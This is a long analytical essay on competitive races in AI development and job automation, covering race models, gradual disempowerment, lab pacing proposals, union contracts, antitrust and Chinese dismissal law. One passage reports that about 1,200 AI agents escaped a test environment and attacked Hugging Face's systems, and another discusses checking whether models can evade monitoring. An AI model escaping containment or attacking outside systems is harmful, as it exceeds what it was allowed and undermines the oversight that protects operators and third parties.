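The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 2 and shows the probability of disaster.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
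|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk, and sometimes wins. When everybody's capability is public, the leader bases its precautions on how far behind the second team is. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can take only 30% of full precautions, because if it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

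Extra rivals can sometimes help. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, having more teams makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took risks.

The model has a single prize, which one team wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a race closer to the present one, in which each laboratory's research adds to a shared danger and rivals see what it has built only after a delay.

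People seem to take more risks when a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but made a setback more likely if the player won or tied the race. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often when their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also tended to encourage it. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in another experiment.

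### When the stake is jobs

Teams in the race model take precautions only because a disaster would hurt the winner too. If the harm d/n is removed from the model, cutting corners is always the best choice and s falls to 0, however few rivals there are. An employer that replaces its staff escapes most of the harm this causes. In the layoff trap, it bears only a little of that harm, through its share of the lost sales.

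The prize for automating first is also smaller than the prize in the race model, because the second firm to automate its invoices still saves on wages and can learn from the first firm's mistakes. The harm doesn't arrive all at once either. In the race model, one reckless winner is enough to cause a disaster, whereas each firm or country that keeps its staff protects those workers whatever the others do, for as long as it can afford to.

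Information can also help, because firms that compete repeatedly can sustain restraint only if they can see one another holding back. Armstrong and colleagues likewise accept that secrecy between teams makes trust harder to build.

Some races may not be prisoner's dilemmas. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. It argues that racing raises risks the racer also bears, that the benefits may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

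If this is right, the race resembles the stag hunt. With invented numbers, a state's payoff might be 4 if both states hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so it holds back if p is above two thirds. Inspections that raised p from a half to three quarters on both sides would end the race without changing either state's payoffs.

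This describes a race to superintelligence better than a race to automate offices. A state may gain from cheaper paperwork even if its rival does not automate, and in that case assurances that the rival will hold back give it no reason to stop. An agreement about the most dangerous systems might not affect jobs either. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime that would limit the computing used in training and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Existing AI systems could keep running, so employers could keep replacing people with them.

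The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed also expected jobs to be the harder problem. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics cause a catastrophe by 2030, falling to 7% if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Even with those precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11%. But the survey counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and 1.7 million people each losing a $60,000 salary for a year would reach that total.

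### Gradual disempowerment

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the conference version of their earlier paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe such loops beyond the economy. Like Drago and Laine, they think firms and states have served people partly because they needed them. They add that cultures that ruined their members' ability to work tended to die out. Because they were needed, people could withhold their work, their money or their votes, and those in charge had to take notice. As AI replaces people in each area, withholding these matters less.

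When people lose influence in one area, they lose more of it in others. Companies that run mostly on AI grow rich and press for laws that suit them. A state that depends on their taxes has less reason to refuse, and AI-made news and entertainment can make the change seem normal. Competition is enough to drive this without any AI system plotting against people, because a firm or ministry that insists on human decisions is slower than one that doesn't.

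People could lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of people and AI whose output no longer reflects what people working alone would value. If such teams outcompete people without AI, important work drifts away from human values even though people are still employed to do it. AI that assists workers would then protect their wages but not human influence.

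The main criticism comes from Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its users don't share, or end with power in the hands of a few people. If AI does what its owners want, the income it earns belongs to them, and they can have AI invest it. A few dozen people would control the leading companies and governments. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would deal with one another repeatedly, so he sees no reason they couldn't agree to stop before they lost control themselves. He guesses that extreme concentration of power is ten times as likely as everybody losing power while AI works as intended.

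His reasoning assumes that owners will keep control of what they own. Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who doesn't decide how to spend them, and shareholders in a company that only AI understands could end up in a similar position. Leaders may also knowingly give up later control for power now. But Davidson is right that the paper needs to explain more concretely how the people at the top would lose out.

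The disagreement is about what happens to the owners. It matters much less to a clerk without investments, because most people lose their wages in both versions.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that speeds the process up. In their account people mostly watch, whereas in the past disruptive machines have provoked revolts. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s, though Jedlička accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger tradition of workers' rights and social security, may absorb job losses with less conflict than the United States.

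### The case for inevitability

In an October 2025 essay, the founders of Mechanize go further than Kulveit and colleagues and treat full automation as certain. Their first piece of evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

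Mechanize also points to societies that developed apart. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they and the Aztecs had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities on a grid and kept officials to administer taxes. Mechanize concludes that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find once they have the means.

The telephone case is good evidence that one inventor's refusal achieves little, because somebody else usually has the same idea. It is weaker evidence about how widely people will use an invention, and the number of jobs lost depends on that.

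Mechanize answers by comparing nuclear power with nuclear weapons. It argues that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams also produce electricity. Nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Yet about eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have them. Some of the others rely on an ally's weapons for protection, but the example still shows that predicting somebody will build a technology is a much weaker claim than predicting everybody will use it.

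The essay then applies the idea to cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a cleaner, but every room still needs one. Robots that need no help can clean a thousand rooms at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cleaner costs $200 a day and does 20 rooms with good tools. That is $10 a room, and only a faster cleaner or a lower wage can reduce it. A robot that costs $50 a day and does ten rooms costs $5 a room, and its price can keep falling. Mechanize accepts that AI will assist people in the short run, and claims only that it will eventually replace them.

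### Drago's reply

Drago answers that societies often leave useful technologies unused. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, although people could have pushed them. The Incas loaded goods onto llamas' backs, even though llamas can pull. These examples disprove the claim that every society adopts the same tools, but neither people had a rival with carts until the Spanish came. They therefore show what can happen without competition, whereas the argument about jobs depends on competition.

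His example of renewable energy is better, because fossil fuel companies competed with it throughout. Governments paid for solar and wind power while it was still too expensive to sell without subsidies, and it grew cheaper as manufacturers made more of it. If every doubling of total output cut the price by 20%, a technology that started at three times its rival's price would match it after five doublings, or 32 times the original output. Drago wants investors and governments to support labour-assisting AI in the same way. He expects a large market, because people whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them employable. He also expects many individual customers to give a company faster feedback than a few large firms would.

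Drago co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, that is building such tools, so both sides in this debate have a commercial interest. A bigger difficulty is that an assistant and a replacement can run on the same model, unlike solar panels and coal plants, which are separate technologies. Money spent on the assistant may therefore also improve the replacement. Drago admits that assistance may not stay competitive on every task. He also warns that people can pay for these tools only while they have wages, so he thinks the choice has to come early.

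Drago's most serious charge is that no evidence could refute Mechanize's thesis. If societies reject a technology, its defenders can always conclude that the technology offered no decisive advantage. Mechanize does this with human cloning, which it sets aside because any edge would take decades to appear. The thesis's defenders therefore need to set a time limit and say beforehand what counts as a decisive advantage, such as large gains within a few years and no close substitute.

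### Technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases of this kind, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* covers three. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research on it. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had approval. American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build.

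Social norms did much to hold technologies back, as did regulators, who take the blame for a bad approval and get little credit for a good one. Feedback loops can also work against a technology. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970, when regulation and protests slowed construction. With fewer plants to learn from, builders didn't find cheaper methods, so nuclear power stayed uncompetitive in many places.

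AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* counts a temptation as resisted only if concern about harm to others, or harm far in the future, outweighed the incentive. Workers facing replacement would need that kind of restraint from employers. But AI Impacts has a serious doubt about its own cases because it's unclear who would have profited from the technologies. No company could have charged the world for a cooler climate, whereas an employer that replaces eight clerks keeps the savings. Taboos also work best on a young field, before many people have built careers in it, and AI is long past that stage.

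In one respect, jobs are easier to protect than AI Impacts' comparison suggests. AI Impacts worries that imperfect norms won't be enough for AI because a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. But job losses grow with the number of employers that install the software, much as nuclear waste grows with the number of plants, so a norm that half of employers followed would still save many jobs.

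The early nuclear age is a less hopeful case. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race after the Second World War, and influential figures considered giving up the American nuclear monopoly. But the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. One lesson researchers draw is that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

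People's expectations also affect the outcome. According to Verfassungsblog, a site for legal debate, proposals to contain advanced AI outright have received little attention, partly because people assume that military and economic competition would defeat them. Jedlička compares such beliefs to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Officials who think restraint is hopeless will put little effort into making it work.

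### How close the substitute is

Mechanize accepts that a technology is easy to forgo when another does nearly the same job at nearly the same price, and Drago plans to build such an alternative. Whether full automation is inevitable therefore depends largely on whether AI that assists workers can be a close substitute for AI that replaces them.

In the earlier invoice example, assisting the ten clerks is as profitable as replacing eight of them only if the clerks bring in an extra $330,000 a year. If they bring in an extra $300,000, a small tax or a loyal customer could cover the $30,000 difference. If they bring in nothing extra, keeping each of the eight jobs costs the firm about $41,000 a year. If the AI were also free, made no mistakes and needed no checking, each job would cost the full $60,000 wage, and the clerk would in effect be receiving income support from the firm.

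The gap therefore tends to widen as AI improves, which favours Mechanize, but it will not widen equally everywhere. In programming, assistance may still be worth more than a salary. Some buyers also want a person for reasons that better software won't change. Parents may refuse to leave a baby with a machine at any price, but few customers would pay extra for an invoice typed by a person.

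## Whether firms can hold back by their own choice

Some employers will keep their staff because using technology to assist them is as profitable as replacing them. Others would have to give up profit to keep their staff, and firms sometimes do, because they expect to be in business for decades and need good staff and loyal customers. Many also have only a few rivals, so they could reach an informal agreement to hold back.

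### What patience can achieve

Voluntary deals fail in the layoff trap because its firms choose how much to automate only once, whereas real competitors choose again every year. In the earlier example, seven firms each gain 0.061 per task when all of them automate 35% of their tasks, but only 0.016 when all automate 65%. Suppose these are yearly profits, and that each firm keeps to 35% until it sees a rival automate more, then automates 65% permanently.

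| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to 35% | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Break ranks | 0.106 | 0.016 |

A firm that stops holding back while others continue gains 0.045 in profit once and loses 0.045 in every later year. It should therefore keep holding back if it values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's, which most healthy firms would easily do.

The rivals also have to notice a breach, though not immediately. If a firm values a profit next year at 90% of the same profit this year, the threat deters it as long as rivals would discover the cheating within about six years. The firm must also expect the understanding to last. If there is more than a 44% chance each year that a newcomer or a price war will end it, the firm does better to cheat now.

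So impatience is not the main obstacle in this example. But 35% is only the level that suits the owners, and firms would need some other motive to hold back further for the workers' sake.

### Why laboratories might hold back

Only a few labs compete at the frontier, and some of them can resist their investors. Anthropic told investors that a single share controlled by its seven founders would carry 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can choose most of its board.

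Good conduct also attracts staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that almost every time, those companies soon took more interest in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to join both races.

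Customers can also punish careless firms. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that laboratories have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because nobody will buy a dangerous product. This pressure works for safety because customers suffer when a product misbehaves, but it protects jobs poorly because the customer is often the employer who gains from replacing people.

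### The proposals to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had got out of control in July. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call the day he made it.

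The only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic took the same position in its S-1 in October.

Both leading laboratories have nevertheless slowed some work voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The leading American laboratories are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real concession.

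A six-week pause is short compared with the speed of AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all development stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before.

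OpenAI published a proposal on the day Anthropic announced its delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards. They argue that common standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If they are right, the laboratories are in something like a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it trusted the others to. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

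### How to measure a limit

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one half would score 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At around 0.76, models began to consistently solve long-standing mathematics problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

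Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the figures but thought the measure too weak to serve as a limit by itself. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Laboratories then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The first column is a close relative of perplexity, on which lower is better, and the second is a capability index, on which higher is better.

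| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects labs to find ways to game the measure. He would combine tests of finished models with checks on whether those models can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build the next one.

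Rivals also need figures they can trust. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's own code, so nobody outside the company can verify them, and labs that train on different data may not get comparable results. Evaluators inside each company could do more to build that trust than any published figure.

### What such limits would do for jobs

The proposals concern AI that escapes control or helps an attacker, but they could also affect jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers could already profit by handing 10% of their staff's tasks to AI but have handed over only 3%. If every lab froze its models tomorrow, employers could still replace people in the remaining 7% of tasks, and falling AI prices would add to that share. The freeze would protect only people whose work AI couldn't do without a better model.

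A limit on perplexity alone might even speed up replacement. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining could make laboratories rely more on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and carry out long tasks as agents. Laboratories would then put more effort into the skills that let AI do a job unsupervised. OpenAI's first condition, that people must be able to monitor a model's behaviour, could also reassure employers who now hesitate to let an agent handle invoices on its own.

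A long delay would still help workers. If Anthropic's six weeks delayed AI taking over a $60,000-a-year job by the same amount of time, the worker would earn another $6,900. Amodei writes about what laboratories could do for safety with an extra year or two. A delay that long would be worth $60,000 to $120,000 to the same worker.

Lab leaders do sometimes discuss replacing human labour. Altman and Pachocki set out a plan in June 2026 that said "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", which TechRadar used as a headline. But a company can reject automating everything and still sell AI that does most clerical work. Neither OpenAI's November proposal nor Kaplan's reply would restrict the sale of systems that do whole jobs.

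### How firmly laboratories keep their promises

A company that sets its own limits can change them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model at the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

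In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints from a critic, Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance of safety. Amodei answered with a list of choices that cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that those costs were substantial. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may accept a cost it can afford today and still refuse to bind itself for the future.

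Joint promises have been no firmer so far. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord on safety controls, outside evaluation and board oversight. Nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It also provides no common auditor or single way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

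### What holding back cost Anthropic

Restraint can also bring a firm into conflict with its customers, including the government. In February 2026 Donald Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Amodei had refused to give way over the company's fear that the military would use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still buy it.

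Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, considering a different legal power, upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the department considered necessary and covered by the contract. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons.

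Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor who enforces its restrictions honestly and openly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The California ruling remained in force after the appeal, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The government has a serious argument, because an army cannot easily depend on a tool whose maker may disable some of its functions. The dispute is evidence against the claim that nobody can resist these incentives. Anthropic kept its limits, lost a large customer and still went public that November. But it had many other customers, and the limits covered only a few uses. A laboratory that refused to sell AI for office work would turn away a much larger share of its business. It might also face a similar dispute, because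 the Pentagon plans to automate its own office work.

### Employers' pledges

The longest record of employers promising not to lay people off predates AI. IBM avoided layoffs for decades, then abandoned the practice in the early 1990s when its mainframe computer business shrank. Lincoln Electric, an Ohio maker of welding equipment, began guaranteeing work to its long-serving American staff in 1958. It kept the guarantee through the deep recession of the early 1980s because it had planned for bad years by making hours and duties flexible, so it could lower labour costs by cutting hours and send factory workers out to sell.

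That method suits a temporary fall in sales better than a permanent fall in the need for labour. A firm can share out less work for two years, but if AI permanently takes over 80% of the invoices, the clerks need other work. Ingka, the largest IKEA retailer, said in 2023 that it had trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers since 2021, while a chatbot took over many routine calls. Ingka could sell the advice, so retraining the workers was closer to profitable assistance than to sacrifice.

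A pledge not to dismiss anyone also leaves an employer free to replace labour by leaving posts unfilled, as in the first stage of pyramid replacement. Current staff keep their jobs, but applicants miss out on jobs they never learn would have existed.

### Limits that unions negotiate

A union contract is harder to drop than a pledge, because the union can go to arbitration or, once the contract ends, strike. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their current contract, which runs until 30 September 2030, rules out fully automated equipment and lets ports bring in partly automated machines only on agreed staffing terms.

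Film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118. The writers' contract prevented studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring a writer to use it. The actors' contract required consent and payment for digital copies of performers, and required studios to notify the union and bargain before using a wholly artificial performer in a role. These terms protected credit, pay and consent more than the number of jobs. The three-year contracts were set to end on 1 May 2026 for the writers and 30 June 2026 for the actors, so both unions would have to bargain again after AI had improved.

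Unions that could hold back automation sometimes agree to it in exchange for benefits. In 1960, Pacific coast dockworkers let employers bring in machines in return for job guarantees and a fund for pay and retirement. Members at the time shared in the gain, but nobody bargained for the people who might have become dockworkers later.

Works councils, which employees elect in Germany and several other European countries, give staff less control. A German firm with more than 20 employees must negotiate with its council before a major reorganisation that would harm staff. The council can't forbid the change, but it can usually force the firm to compensate those who lose their jobs. A common rule of thumb is half a month's pay for each year of service. If the eight clerks in the invoice example had each worked ten years, they would receive $200,000 in total, which the firm's savings would cover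 in less than ten months.

### When cooperation breaks the law

Rivals who agree to hold back may be breaking competition law. The American Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts do not weigh the benefits of a bare agreement among competitors to limit output before condemning it. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could be treated this way. Companies would be in a much better legal position if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable.

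Lawyers disagree about how strict the courts would be. David Lawrence, formerly a policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is therefore lawful. But John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that good intentions may not be enough, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. In a different kind of case, the European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than the law required.

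On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. The complaint relies on the executives' public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei wrote that some safety talks would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers present this as proof that both men knew the legal risk. Public statements that show rivals a firm is holding back can therefore also be used as evidence of an illegal agreement.

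AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Officials are sceptical. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect established firms from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, head of the antitrust division, has offered to meet any lab with a concern. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, guidance from 2014 already favours sharing technical information about cyber threats, but it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development.

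Employers who agreed among themselves to automate less would probably have a weaker antitrust defence than the laboratories, because they could not claim to be preventing a disaster and their customers would pay higher prices. American law exempts most collective bargaining from antitrust rules, so a union can ask every employer in an industry for the same limit on automation, which the employers could not safely arrange themselves.

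### Where restraint can last

| | Parties | Can others see a breach? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer's no-layoff pledge | One firm | Layoffs yes, unfilled posts hardly | Nobody, unless it is in a contract |
| Pact among employers to automate less | Often many firms | Hardly | Nobody, and courts may strike it down |
| Laboratories' limits on capability | A few, with others months behind | Only with evaluators inside | Nobody yet |
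| Dockworkers' contract | One union and an employers' alliance | Yes | Arbitrators and the union |

Restraint should last longest where a few parties deal with one another for years, can see what the others do, and face an outside penalty for cheating. Ports fit this description well. A terminal operator can't hide an automated crane or move the terminal to another coast, and a new port takes many years to build.

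AI labs are few enough to coordinate, and they could check that each other were holding back if evaluators worked inside all of them. But firms outside an agreement could keep going. Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones, so a limit that bound only American companies for longer than that would give away their lead. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

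Most office employers have none of these advantages. An insurer competes with dozens of others, including new firms that never had a claims department to protect. It can replace claims handlers with machines over several years by not replacing those who leave, and its rivals would see only that its costs had fallen.

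## Whether governments can hold back

A government can make every insurer pay more to replace a claims handler, a cost that no insurer would accept alone. None of them then loses customers to a domestic rival by keeping its staff. But governments have foreign rivals, and many want automation for reasons of their own. China is the main test of how governments balance these pressures, because its leaders set targets for spreading AI through the economy and also fear that mass unemployment could cause unrest.

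### Chinese limits on dismissal

Chinese companies must seek government approval for job cuts that exceed 10% of their workforce, according to *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Khaleej Times. The wording of the Labour Contract Law is milder. It requires a firm that plans to dismiss at least 20 people, or at least a tenth of its staff, to consult the union or the employees 30 days ahead and report its plan to the labour office, which gives officials a chance to object.

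A different rule lets an employer dismiss individual workers, with notice and severance pay, if a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made their contract impossible to carry out. Workers in Hangzhou and Beijing have tested whether replacement by AI counts as such a change.

The Hangzhou worker, whom the court identifies only as Zhou, joined an AI company in November 2022. He earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month checking language models' answers and filtering out illegal or private content. When models took over the checking, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, so it ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan. Zhou went to arbitration for more money and won. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* reports that the company then lost in a district court and again on appeal. The appeal court reasoned that a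 "major change" means something like a relocation or a merger, and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

In the Beijing case, an arbitration panel ruled for a map data collector whose employer had automated his work. The panel found that the company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive and that dismissing him shifted the risk of that decision onto him, so it made the company bear the cost. Like this ruling, a tax on an externality doesn't require anyone to have meant harm.

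Both disputes were about money. Chinese law lets an unlawfully dismissed worker choose reinstatement or double the usual severance, and Zhou sought compensation. Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* puts his award at 260,000 yuan. Xinhua calls the award additional, so the dismissal may have cost the company about 572,000 yuan in all, or 23 months of his salary. If the models cost little to run, the company would recover that sum in about two years. Thubron's *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers* notes that employers can still reorganise around AI if they negotiate, retrain people and offer them reasonable posts.

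The rulings also reach few people directly. Chinese courts publish such cases as examples, which guide other judges without binding them, and each dismissed worker has to bring a case. A Bloomberg column carried by Investor.bg calls such rulings too weak a tool for a shock of this size. China's State Council said in May 2026 that it was working on comprehensive AI legislation (Zhang, 2026, *Surge in AI-related court cases*). Other countries have different rules. French law, for example, lists technological change among the valid economic grounds for dismissal.

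### What Chinese firms did next

Companies have kept replacing people, in ways that attract less attention. Nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising told Reuters about small, quiet layoffs. A contractor at a large internet firm in Hangzhou said the firm began dismissing contractors in March 2026, after ordering staff to use AI agents, and was also hiring fewer graduates. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division expected gradual cuts and unfilled posts instead of one mass layoff. A producer of short online dramas said production groups in her department had shrunk to about ten people each.

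These accounts are anecdotes, and nobody has published a count of Chinese jobs lost to AI. The Associated Press' *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (2026) describes a larger case, in which a Beijing programmer lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, well above the 20 dismissals at which a firm must report its plan. Citibank estimates that roughly 70 million Chinese jobs, 9.6% of the total, are at high risk from AI, but this is a figure for possible losses. Researchers have measured AI adoption among industrial firms. Official youth unemployment is above 16%, but young people in China had trouble finding work before AI agents arrived.

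Protecting current employees can discourage hiring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a graduate costs a firm 100,000 yuan a year and brings in 120,000, and that there is an even chance AI will take over the job after two years. The firm expects to gain 40,000 yuan in those two years. If dismissing the graduate would cost 50,000, the expected dismissal cost is 25,000, so the firm still hires. If dismissal would cost 100,000, the expected cost is 50,000, so the firm doesn't hire. The Bloomberg column warns that this could deepen the division between workers with protected jobs and people trying to get them.

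The Chinese rules still slow replacement. A company with 1,000 employees that loses 10% of them to resignation and retirement each year, and fills none of the vacancies, has about 590 left after five years. A company that could dismiss people freely might reach that number in a month. The Chinese government has therefore shown it can delay replacement for people who already have jobs. It has not tried to stop companies from automating the work, and it reportedly warns technology firms only against laying people off as they adopt AI.

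### The bills in Congress

American law leaves employers much freer to dismiss staff. Several members of Congress have proposed measures to address this, some of which would change employers' incentives to replace people, while others would only help workers after they lose their jobs.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026. It would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they process or on their revenue from AI services, whichever yields more. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, the rates start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and rise as unemployment rises. The bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none, according to PRIA's summary, *AI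 Tax and Work Protection Act*.

The money would pay for public jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care. If all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's current revenue were taxable, a 3% rate would raise about $3.5 billion a year. At $70,000 a job (an invented figure), that would fund 50,000 jobs, equal to about a third of the job cuts that American employers have blamed on AI this year.

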